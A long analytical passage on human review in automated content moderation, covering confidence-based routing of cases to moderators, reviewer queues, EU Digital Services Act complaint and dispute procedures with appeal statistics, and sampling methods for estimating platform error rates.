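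Routing uncertain cases to people is useful to the extent that a model's mistakes are among them. Hu tested this by assuming that people review the half of the items with the lowest model confidence, and counting the errors in the other half. Gemma-2-9B had an error rate of 17.3% overall and 8.4% in the high-confidence half, so about a quarter of its mistakes would have gone unreviewed. The share was about a sixth for Qwen2.5-32B and nearly two fifths for OLMo-2-7B, compared with half if the items for review were chosen at random.

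The scores do contain useful information about errors, so Dietrich is too pessimistic about whether software can pick out hard cases. But many mistakes made with high confidence remain even when people review half of all items, and the platform in the invented example reviews only 1%. Llama-3.1-8B did especially badly, flagging 85% of harmless items. Its confidence on harmless items exceeded its accuracy by about 73 percentage points. It flagged, for example, a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents.

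These models are small and no longer new, so the large platforms probably have better ones. Hu also didn't break the errors down by dialect or social group, so it's still unclear whether reclaimed slurs are especially common among the confident mistakes, as Dietrich would expect.

### Looking for doubt elsewhere

A model's answers to several questions about a comment can also show doubt. Yadav asked the cheap model ten yes/no questions about each comment at once, such as whether it was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. When several answers were borderline, raters were more likely to disagree. Given one comment from the most disputed quarter and one from the rest, this signal ranked the more disputed one higher 75% of the time. The model's plain confidence did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The advantage was much smaller on a subset of 435 comments,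 and specialised toxicity classifiers didn't benefit at all.

The plain score was still better at finding automatic decisions that were likely to be serious mistakes. A platform therefore has to decide whether its moderators are there to settle disputed posts or to prevent serious mistakes, because the two jobs need different signals.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. Its inputs are the probabilities behind the language model's answer, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it labelled the case inconclusive. The language model can use that label either because the evidence is insufficient, in which case a senior reviewer should look at the case, or because the policy doesn't cover the case, in which case someone should fix the policy.

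On English texts judged by GPT-4o mini, this method sent 148 of about 900 cases to people, while the best simple confidence rule sent 331. Both methods seem to have caught somewhat over 100 of the 150 mistakes in the test, based on a calculation from the published scores. The new method therefore sends people less than half as many cases, but still misses roughly a third of the mistakes. Results were mixed on videos in 12 languages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the method sent only 20 of some 300 test videos to reviewers. The model had made 45 wrong decisions, so at least 25 of them went unreviewed. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, because it raised their confidence without making it more accurate.

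Most of the team works for Zefr, the video-vetting company, and the team measured the harm of a mistake by the customers the business would lose. A wrongful removal therefore counts for nothing if the person who posted isn't a customer or doesn't leave. The method would also work with other measures of harm, and a platform that gave wrongful removals a high weight would send far more cases to people.

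### When reviewers are scarce

Cost formulas like Yadav's assume that a moderator is available whenever a doubtful post arrives. Lykouris and Weng (2024) drop that assumption in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. In their model, the software makes three decisions.

The first decision is classification. The software can tell a post's type from features such as a sensitive word, but not how harmful the particular post is. It removes the post at once if the average harm of its type is above zero, and otherwise keeps it. The second is admission, which determines whether the post also joins the queue for human review. The third is scheduling, which determines the next case when a moderator becomes free. The moderator finds out the post's true harm and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. A post that the software removed stays down while it waits, so human review of removals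 is not ex-ante.

Let $r$ be the expected loss per period from relying on the software's decision, and $\ell$ the number of periods for which people would view the post. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is $r\ell$. If a moderator gets to it after $d$ periods, the loss is $r$ times $d$ or $\ell$, whichever is smaller. But admitting it also makes later posts wait longer. Lykouris and Weng therefore admit a post only if

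$$\beta r \ell \ge Q$$

where $Q$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and $\beta$ is a constant that balances the two kinds of loss.

In one of the paper's simulations, for example, posts of the first type are harmful half the time, so the software's decision is wrong half the time ($r = 0.5$), and people view them for 10,000 periods. Posts of the second type are harmful 95% of the time ($r = 0.05$), and people view them for 1,000 periods. With the paper's $\beta$ of about 0.007, a post of the first type joins the queue as long as no more than 35 posts of that type are waiting. A post of the second type joins only if no others of its type are waiting. When a moderator becomes free, she gets the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

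Fixed thresholds cannot respond to a queue in this way. In another simulation, the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two and then recovered. The queue-based rule stayed close to a theoretical optimum, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse. Sending everything to people also fails when there are too few of them. If posts arrive twice as fast as moderators can review them, the queue grows until moderators are reviewing posts that everyone has stopped looking at. This supports Dietrich's view of full review, but only for a platform with a fixed staff.

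A second weakness of thresholds is that an average can hide a lot of variation. Suppose every post of one type is very slightly harmful. The average harm is borderline, but removal is always right, so a reviewer adds nothing. In another type, 80% of posts are clearly harmful and 20% are clearly valuable. The average is well above the line, so a threshold rule removes them all, and one removal in five is wrong. Reviewers would be more useful on the second type. Posts that contain a particular slur could easily be of this type, because some people use it as abuse and others quote or reclaim it.

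#### Types that nobody reviews

Moderators' decisions also serve as training data, so the software learns nothing from posts they never review. In Lykouris and Weng's simulation with the two types, a common learning method always kept the queue for the first type longer than the queue for the second, and moderators reviewed none of the roughly 38,000 posts of the second type. With no data, the software estimated their average harm at zero and left them all up, although 95% were harmful.

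The remedy is to force some reviews. If the software can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, one post of that type goes to the head of the queue. Only one such post can be there at a time. This answers Dietrich well when the software misjudges a whole category, such as posts in a dialect missing from the training data, provided its features can distinguish that category from others. It does little for exceptions within a category. Once the software has learned that 95% of a type is harmful, the forced reviews stop, and the harmless 5% is removed with the rest unless moderators have spare time to review it.

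The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they were right only 90% of the time, as in the invented example, a review would be less useful, and for a type that is already 95% predictable it could do more harm than good.

### Reach, severity and chance

Another reply to Dietrich is that a platform can send cases to moderators for reasons besides doubt, for example because many people will see the post or because a mistake would be serious. Lykouris and Weng, drawing on papers from 2021 and 2022, describe a Meta queue that worked partly like this. Meta has since moved towards AI-first enforcement.

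A case arises when a user reports a post, a classifier flags a possible violation, or an earlier case leads to a new one. It joins one of several queues, depending on its attributes. Within each queue, the software ranks cases by predicted views, severity and review time. When a moderator becomes free, the system picks a queue that suits her language and other skills and gives her the top case. The system can reserve a percentage of reviews for each queue so that none waits indefinitely. The moderator can keep the post up, remove it, transfer the case to another queue or return it to the same one.

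Reviewers may also get some borderline posts that the software has already removed in the automatic band, depending on the type of post, how many views it has had and whether its score is below a manually set limit. This probably wouldn't have helped the woman, because her video had hardly any views before the software deleted it and its score of 0.96 wasn't borderline.

One version of Meta's ranking adds a constant to a post's predicted future views and multiplies the sum by the post's severity. With a constant of 100, a post with a severity of 0.2 and 10,000 expected views gets 2,020 points, while one with a severity of 0.9 and 200 expected views gets 270. This is a sensible way to limit the public's exposure to harmful content. But harmless posts have a severity of zero, so a review that clears an innocent person adds nothing to the total that the system is designed to maximise. Lykouris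 and Weng, by contrast, count the removal of a harmless post as a loss.

Routing cases to moderators by reach could have caught the mistaken restrictions on President Lula's campaign and the No Kings coalition, regardless of their scores. It helps someone with 50 followers much less. A platform could instead rank automated removals by how much a mistake would harm the speaker, so that moderators reviewed deleted accounts before deleted jokes. It would still need enough moderators to review more than the top of the list.

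Of these replies, only random checks select posts without relying on the software's predictions. If moderators check 1% of the 7,000 automated removals in the invented example, they can expect to find three or four of the 350 innocent posts. To find half, they would have to check 3,500 removals. Among the posts left up, about one in 730 breaks a rule, so 1,000 random checks would turn up one or two. Random checks therefore give any one person little protection. They are more useful for estimating how often the automated decisions are wrong. A platform that finds too many errors just above its upper threshold can raise the threshold and send those posts to people.

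Other services can need less checking. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a chatbot whose unresolved tasks go to human agents. A customer whose problem remains unsolved will usually say so in the same conversation, but a platform can't tell a confident wrongful removal from a correct one, at least until the post's author objects.

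## Human review after a user complains

The woman whose video the software deleted can use a complaint to tell the platform why she read the racist message aloud. Dietrich's worry about how software picks the hard cases doesn't apply here, because the woman picks this one herself and the score of 0.96 no longer matters.

Users are fairly good at choosing which decisions to contest. TikTok reverses nearly half of the decisions that users in the EU contest, whereas a random check of its automated decisions would find about one mistake in 42, if TikTok's accuracy figure is right.

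### From the notice to the courts

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online platforms, sets out a sequence of remedies. Husovec (2024) describes the sequence step by step in *Fair Moderation Process*.

Article 17 requires the platform to send the woman a statement of reasons. The duty covers removed posts, reduced visibility, lost income and suspended accounts. The statement must be easy to understand and tell her how to object. According to *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), it must also disclose the use of automated decision-making.

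Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a user whose post is removed six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform has to reverse a wrong decision without undue delay and send the user a reasoned answer either way. Small companies are exempt. People who reported a post that stayed up can complain too, so complaint review can correct missed violations, while human approval of removals cannot. Husovec infers that, because a platform must be able to restore contested content, it may at first only disable access to it rather than delete it.

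If the complaint fails, or if she prefers to skip it, Article 21 lets her go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent, officially certified organisation. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that its staff ask the platform for the content and judge whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own policies. Most disputes are about those policies, since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The procedure is less useful to a user who thinks the policy itself is unfair.

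The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Husovec describes a system of second opinions that platforms "cannot easily ignore and must pay for if they lose". He and Lenka Fiala tested the idea in earlier research. They expected the cost of lost disputes to push platforms to make fewer mistakes.

The last resort is a court, where her rights depend on national law.

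None of these steps keeps the video online in the meantime. While the EU was still drafting the DSA, *Absicherung von Nutzerrechten auf Online-Plattformen* (2021), by the German consumer federation vzbv, proposed a rule that could require platforms to leave content up while they reviewed it, except for especially serious and obvious violations. The final law has no such rule. News outlets get something close to it from a separate law, the European Media Freedom Act. Vargas Penagos explains that a very large platform must give a media service reasons before suspending the service's account or restricting its content, and must normally allow it 24 hours to reply.

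### Does a person have to read each complaint?

Under Article 20(6), platforms may not let software alone decide complaints. Qualified staff must have "supervision" of the decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to examine every complaint or only supervise the system that handles them.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the second reading in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point out that supervision can happen at a high level. They also rely on Recital 58 in the law's preamble, under which complaint-handling systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". On their reading, the law requires human review of the system, but not necessarily of each complaint.

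The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price identify six roles that a human in the loop can play, and Griffin and Stallman consider three of them important for handling complaints.

| Role | Purpose of having a person | Griffin and Stallman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors and bias | Important |
| Justificatory | To give reasons and so make decisions more legitimate | Important |
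| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the people affected | Doubtful |
| Accountability | To have someone who can bear liability or blame | Less relevant, because the DSA already regulates liability |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | Important |
| "Warm body" | To preserve human jobs | A very bad reason, given moderators' working conditions |

Griffin and Stallman make a practical argument similar to Dietrich's. In three months, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Reviewing even just the contested removals would overload moderators who already work to strict quotas, and lead to more rubber-stamping. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-paid group of experts examine representative samples, work out what triggered the mistakes and improve the software.

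Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose access to a platform altogether. They think these users should generally be able to appeal to a human customer service representative and communicate with that person properly, because losing an account can mean losing income, reputation and friends. They would allow narrow exceptions to this, for instance for spam and duplicate accounts.

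Husovec, by contrast, reads the law as requiring people to oversee the reasoned decisions that platforms issue on complaints. He writes that the minimum is a proper response to the user's objections. Two law firms report a similar position in their summaries of draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) says that staff must review complaints, and Morais Leitão's *EDPB issues Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* says that "meaningful human review is required".

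The wording gives this reading considerable support. In the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, paragraph 6 applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 is about the reasoned decision that each complainant receives. If software alone rejects the woman's complaint, that decision seems solely automated, even if experts checked a sample of other people's complaints the same week. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it.

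Griffin and Stallman still have a point about "supervision", which is a weak word for deciding each case. The EU's Copyright Directive is more direct, since it makes "decisions to disable access to or remove uploaded content" subject to human review. Vargas Penagos considers Article 20(6) broad enough for many arrangements, from ordinary qualified moderators to a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board. Some human involvement in every complaint seems to be the better reading, but it could consist of a moderator approving an answer that software has drafted. That would bring back automation bias. (Under the separate rule on automated decisions in EU data protection law, the draft from the EDPB (2025) treats a removal as solely automated if the human involvement isn't meaningful.)

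Griffin and Stallman's argument about dignity is less convincing. They doubt that having a badly paid worker on another continent glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. This is a good objection to hurried review by badly treated staff, but it doesn't show that a careful answer from a person would be worthless. Two of the roles they keep, giving reasons and connecting the system with its users, also concern a particular user. Expert review of a sample may prevent later wrongful removals, but the woman won't learn from it why the platform rejected her explanation.

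### How complaints end

According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions.

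| Type of case | Period | Cases | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints (European Commission) | Since the DSA began to apply | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| TikTok only | July–December 2025 | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube only | July–December 2025 | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Out-of-court disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
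| Out-of-court disputes, very large platforms (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases in which it saw the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

The out-of-court figures range from 52% to 88%, and much of the gap probably comes from default decisions. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user without seeing it. It did so in 7,378 cases, 72% of its decisions. Maynard wonders whether the 85.5% reflects stronger cases or platforms that are too lenient towards their own decisions when they review complaints. If that figure includes many default decisions, it reflects platforms' failure to respond more than either of these explanations.

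For a user like the woman, the more relevant figure is the one for posts removed under hate speech rules. Appeals Centre Europe saw the content in 77 such cases and overturned 35 removals, or 45%. Its reviewers disagreed with platforms more often when the platforms had left reported hate speech online, in 70% of 1,433 cases. These are contested cases, and civil society groups submitted many of them in bulk, so they don't represent all reported posts.

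Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the platform will carry out the decision. Appeals Centre Europe says it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, although the Commission describes the overturned decisions as "restoring content and accounts". The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes that three civil society groups had brought over content left online, and it knows of only a handful that platforms have implemented. Meta did restore an artistic nude by a Czech photographer in March 2026, after the photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025. Facebook had removed the picture although the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require.

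### Why reversals don't measure errors

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". It has the same weakness as YouTube's appeal figures from 2020, since people who complain are not a random sample. Let $e$ be the share of all actions that are wrong, $c_w$ the share of wronged users who complain and $c_r$ the share of rightly sanctioned users who complain. If every review reaches the right answer, the reversal rate is

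$$R = \frac{e\,c_w}{e\,c_w + (1-e)\,c_r}$$

Platforms know $R$, but they can't calculate $e$ from it unless they also know how likely each group is to complain. In the invented example below, two platforms publish identical complaint statistics, although one makes more than three times as many mistakes as the other.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong actions | 30,000 | 100,000 |
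| Complaints from wronged users | 12,000 (40% of them) | 12,000 (12% of them) |
| Complaints from rightly sanctioned users | 19,400 (2.0% of them) | 19,400 (2.2% of them) |
| Reversal rate | 38% | 38% |
| Wrong actions that nobody corrects | 18,000 | 88,000 |

Real reviews are sometimes wrong too. If the software that removed a post also decides the complaint, using the same information, it will probably reach the same decision, and the low reversal rate will make the platform look accurate. YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate could mean that its original decisions were good, that its reviews were poor or that it received many complaints without merit. The shopping platform SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions. Perhaps sellers supplied missing product information, in which case the original decisions may have been reasonable when SHEIN made them. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints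 but not their outcomes.

Reversals can still give a rough minimum for errors. TikTok's 46.2% reversal rate comes to about 7.1 million reversed decisions in six months, equal to 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative. That is slightly more than the 2.4% error rate implied by its claim that 97.6% of automated decisions are correct, and it leaves out wrong decisions that nobody complained about. The comparison is loose, because some complaints may have come from people whose reports TikTok rejected, and others may have concerned moderators' decisions or actions from an earlier period. But it gives some reason to doubt that the 97.6% figure accounts for every mistake TikTok later recognises.

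### Who complains, and when

TikTok received about six complaints for every 100 actions it took on its own initiative. That is about twice YouTube's rate in spring 2020, but it still leaves most actions unexamined. Very few users go on to an out-of-court dispute. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

This weakens the financial pressure that Husovec and Fiala hoped for. If each lost dispute cost a platform €100, the 6,641 disputes that platforms lost in those six months would have cost them about €660,000 in total. Checking TikTok's automated removals in the EU before they took effect would cost at least $70 million a year in wages, so paying for lost disputes is far cheaper than preventing the mistakes.

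Some people may try to complain and give up. HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, describes incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) also reports that some out-of-court bodies take months to respond. Complaining also carries a risk, because platforms may suspend users who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard finds 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Many may have been justified, but the platform that made the contested decision also judges whether the complaint is unfounded.

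These obstacles probably don't affect everyone equally. Someone who has little time, writes the platform's language badly or expects unfair treatment from institutions has less reason to complain. Suppose a system wrongly removes 10,000 posts from each of two communities, and 40% of the affected users complain in one but only 10% in the other. If every complaint succeeds, 6,000 mistakes remain in the first community and 9,000 in the second, so the second is left worse off even though the complaint process is fair. A platform that uses successful complaints to improve its software would also learn more about its mistakes in the first community.

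The available figures don't show whether this happens, since they don't break complaints down by social group. Language is one likely barrier, because Appeals Centre Europe accepts content in most EU languages but users have to fill in its forms in one of seven. But Slovakia is among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, even though Slovak isn't one of the seven. Organised groups may explain part of that. The Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes over hate speech against Roma, migrants and others, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review.

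Outside organisations can search for hate speech that stays up and report it, but they can't easily do the same for wrongly deleted posts, which only the author and the platform can see. Groups whose members lose posts without complaining will therefore find it harder to get help from these organisations.

#### After the audience has gone

Even a successful complaint can come too late. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. Vargas Penagos quotes a 1991 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights called news "a perishable commodity" because even a short delay can deprive it of its value. Suppose the woman's video would get 80% of its views in the first two days and the platform restores it on the third. She recovers at most a fifth of the audience, and less if the platform no longer recommends a video that is three days old.

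People attacked in a post have the opposite problem, because the post stays up while they complain. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram during or after a Champions League match. Appeals Centre Europe had decided 20 of them by the time of its report, all against Meta, but several of the posts were still online.

#### If more people complained

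Removing the barriers to complaints would increase the workload, which is Griffin and Stallman's main practical worry. The current workload looks manageable for TikTok, which received 15.4 million complaints in half a year, or about 84,000 a day. At five minutes per complaint, and with the working hours assumed for prior review, TikTok would need about 1,000 moderators on shift each day, or 1,650 employees. That is a little under half of its EU moderators in August 2026. Checking every automated removal in advance at the same pace would require almost seven times as many people.

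If complaints rose from six to 24 per 100 actions, TikTok would need about 6,600 employees to handle them, more than its whole EU moderation workforce in October 2024. Human review of complaints is affordable partly because most people don't complain. A platform could respond to a surge by spending less time on each case or by letting software decide the complaints. Many people who have lost their accounts believe software already does.

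### Disabled accounts

Losing an account is worse than losing a post. The owner can lose years of photos, contact with friends and sometimes a business, and can no longer use the account to protest. Griffin and Stallman make their exception for these cases, and the Oversight Board took up its first such case in 2026.

The Oversight Board's June decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta permanently disabled in 2025. Two posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third used a sexual insult against her. She complained to Meta employees she knew. The first review removed the insult but missed the threats. A second review identified them and led to the ban.

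The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe and credible. But it criticised Meta for failing to review the threats promptly and pointed out that a target without connections inside the company would have had no recourse. It also found the rules on disabling accounts unclear and the range of penalties too narrow. Meta's ten earlier restrictions had only stopped the account from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension for breaking its rules, so the next serious penalty was a permanent ban.

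The case drew more than 750 public comments that met the Board's terms. Many came from people who had lost accounts and said they had received no explanation, couldn't appeal or got a rejection within moments. Some said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. The Board also calls the reports of instant rejections anecdotal. Still, a rejection within moments is good evidence that no person considered the appeal.

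According to the Board, appeals against disabled accounts are not effective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". It wants platforms to let users explain in writing why a ban is wrong, and to prioritise human review in "edge cases". Griffin and Stallman go further and would give almost everyone who loses access a person to talk to. If only edge cases get human review, a person or a system has to recognise them first, which is the sorting problem Dietrich identified. The Board's principles are only guidance. It treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, and users still can't appeal to it over a lost account.

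*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) uses New York Times reporting to describe several people in this position. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her it would permanently delete all her information, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin describes the appeal as automated.

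Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

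These reports seem to conflict with Meta's own account. That same March, it told users that people make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement" and that its move to AI would not change this. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may explain the bans, but it doesn't explain who rejected the appeals.

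Both accounts could be true if "final" refers to a later stage that most users never reach, although Hanson's message left her no later stage. A person may have approved the rejections so quickly, or explained them so badly, that users thought they were automatic. Or Meta may not have followed its own policy in these cases. Meta could clear up much of this by publishing how many account appeals a person decides and how long those decisions take.

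The dispute about Article 20(6) matters for the Hansons because they run their business from Portugal. On Husovec's reading, Meta broke the rule if software alone rejected the appeal. On Griffin and Stallman's reading, supervision of the system could be enough for most complaints, but their exception for lost accounts would still have given her a person to speak to. Article 20 also requires platforms to tell complainants about out-of-court dispute settlement, so a message that only ruled out another review would have been incomplete.

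Appeals Centre Europe currently offers little help to users whose accounts have been suspended. By March 2026, it had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 were eligible. Platforms supplied the material it needed to decide fewer than 150 of these. It sided with the user in 35% of those decisions, a lower rate than for removed posts, so many contested suspensions may be justified. Meta accounted for more than 4,600 of the eligible disputes and sent the content for fewer than 100. Most of Meta's remaining disputes can end in a default decision for the user, but these decisions are made without reviewing what the account posted, and Meta is free to ignore them.

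## Measuring a system's errors from samples

A random sample avoids the bias in complaint figures. If the platform picks removals at random and has people check them, the share of mistakes in the sample will be close to the share among all removals, including the many that nobody contested. The ex-post monitoring that Dietrich considers feasible depends heavily on such samples.

### Drawing and checking the sample

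Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company does this for Facebook and Instagram. Meta draws samples of content it has acted on, in several languages, and people label each item as violating or harmless. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The share labelled violating is the estimate of precision. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate, so Meta states a range, for instance 98 to 99%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if Meta repeated the process with 100 fresh samples, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true figure.

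The number of items $n$ that a platform needs depends on the error rate it expects, $e$, and on the margin it will accept on either side of the estimate, $m$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a 95% interval extends in each direction. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of one percentage point,

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}460$$

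The total number of removals doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,460 items are enough whether the platform removed ten million posts or a billion. But cutting the margin of error to half a point takes four times as many items, about 13,800.

Dietrich is right that this is feasible. If three people each spent five minutes on each of the 3,460 items, the work would take about 124 seven-hour shifts in total. Checking all of TikTok's automated removals in the EU at five minutes per case would take 6,800 shifts every day.

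A sample that takes little work to review also covers very few of a system's decisions. If TikTok had drawn 3,460 items from its roughly 105 million automated EU removals in the second half of 2025, each removal would have had about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being reviewed again. A sample of this size would almost certainly have missed the restrictions Wallace describes on President Lula's campaign and the No Kings coalition. If it had included one of them, the estimated error rate would have risen by 0.03 percentage points.

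### What the software leaves up

A sample of removed posts contains no missed violations, so it can't reveal that a platform achieves high precision by deleting only the most blatant posts. A platform has to sample the content that stays up, or views of that content, to find out what it misses.

Platforms usually sample views, which gives them prevalence. In Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a team at the image-sharing platform Pinterest describes a system that has done this daily for over a year. If $C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received that day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, prevalence is

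$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

A plain random sample is inefficient because violations are rare. If prevalence is 0.1% and the platform wants a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, the formula for $n$ gives about 384,000 views, nearly all of which would be harmless.

A platform can estimate prevalence more precisely by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 90% of violating views fall within the 1% of views with the highest risk scores. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about ten violating ones, and the margin of error would be roughly 0.06 percentage points, more than half the prevalence of 0.1%. If the platform instead draws half of the sample from the highest-risk 1%, it will find about 450 violating views there. It then weights the two halves by their actual shares of all views, 1%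 and 99%, so that the high-risk half doesn't inflate the estimate. The margin of error falls to about 0.03 points.

Pinterest uses a finer version of the same idea. The chance $p_j$ of drawing an item is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, and the estimate divides each drawn item $i$ by the chance it had:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

At the same labelling budget, sampling by scores as well as views yielded 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone. But weighting the scores too heavily widens the interval. In a simulation, raising them to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide, because the few low-scoring items that were still sampled counted for a very large number of views.

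This partly answers Dietrich's objection to letting software sort the cases. Every item keeps a known chance of selection, even one with a very low score, and the scores determine only the size of that chance. Dobi and colleagues also simulated scores that had become much less accurate. The interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed close to the true value.

Pinterest's labels come mainly from a language model that can also process images. Human labelling had limited such studies to once a month or once a quarter. The model's labels cost about 95% less than human ones, and the system now handles more than a million items a day. Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, so an item in the sample stays up even if the model labels it as breaking a rule.

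### Groups that an average hides

A small group's posts barely affect the overall error rate, even if the software is wrong about many of them. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 0.5% of them in one dialect. The software misreads this dialect, so 40% of these removals are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. The platform checks a random sample of 3,460 removals.

| | Removals | Wrong removals | Items in the sample | Expected mistakes in the sample |
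|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect group | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 17 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 99,500 (10%) | 3,443 | 344 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 101,500 (10.15%) | 3,460 | 351 |

The dialect group's extra mistakes raise the overall rate by only 0.15 points, far less than the one-point margin, so nobody looking at the total would notice them.

An analyst who knew which 17 items were in the dialect might notice the seven mistakes, because an ordinary group of that size would have one or two. But she would probably overlook a smaller gap. If the error rate for the dialect were 20%, twice the average, the sample would contain about three or four mistakes in the dialect, and a group with an average error rate would have at least three about one time in four. If she compared hundreds of groups of this size, dozens would have that many by chance.

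The usual remedy is stratified sampling. The platform divides its removals into groups, draws enough items from each, and weights each group's error rate by its share of all removals. About 370 items from the dialect group would measure its 40% error rate to within five points. A simple random sample would need about 74,000 removals to include that many. The weighting keeps the overall error rate correct at 10.15% (99.5% of 10% plus 0.5% of 40%).

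Measuring a small group takes as many labels as measuring a large one, so the total grows quickly as groups are added. A platform that wanted separate figures for 20 languages, ten rules and five types of content would have 1,000 groups and need about 370,000 labels. Most human teams could not label that many, but Pinterest's model labels well over that number in a day.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a partial version of this. To estimate how many removals were wrong, Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals of that kind and adds up the results. Meta explains that overall precision mostly reflects spam, because each quarter Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items for spam but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. If 5% of 200 million spam removals and 30% of eight million incitement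 removals were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 6%. Applying that rate to incitement would give 480,000 wrongful removals instead of 2.4 million.

When a subset has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. This is reasonable for estimating a total, but it assumes that precision is the same for a small group as for the broader category, so it can't show whether the group is treated worse. If the platform in the table did this for the dialect, it would estimate about 500 wrongful removals for the group instead of 2,000.

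#### Knowing which groups to look for

A platform can only stratify a sample by groups it has thought of and can identify. An account's language setting doesn't reveal a dialect, and a platform may have no record of its users' ethnicity or religion. It could use software to recognise the dialect, but that software may be least accurate on the same posts that the moderation system misclassifies.

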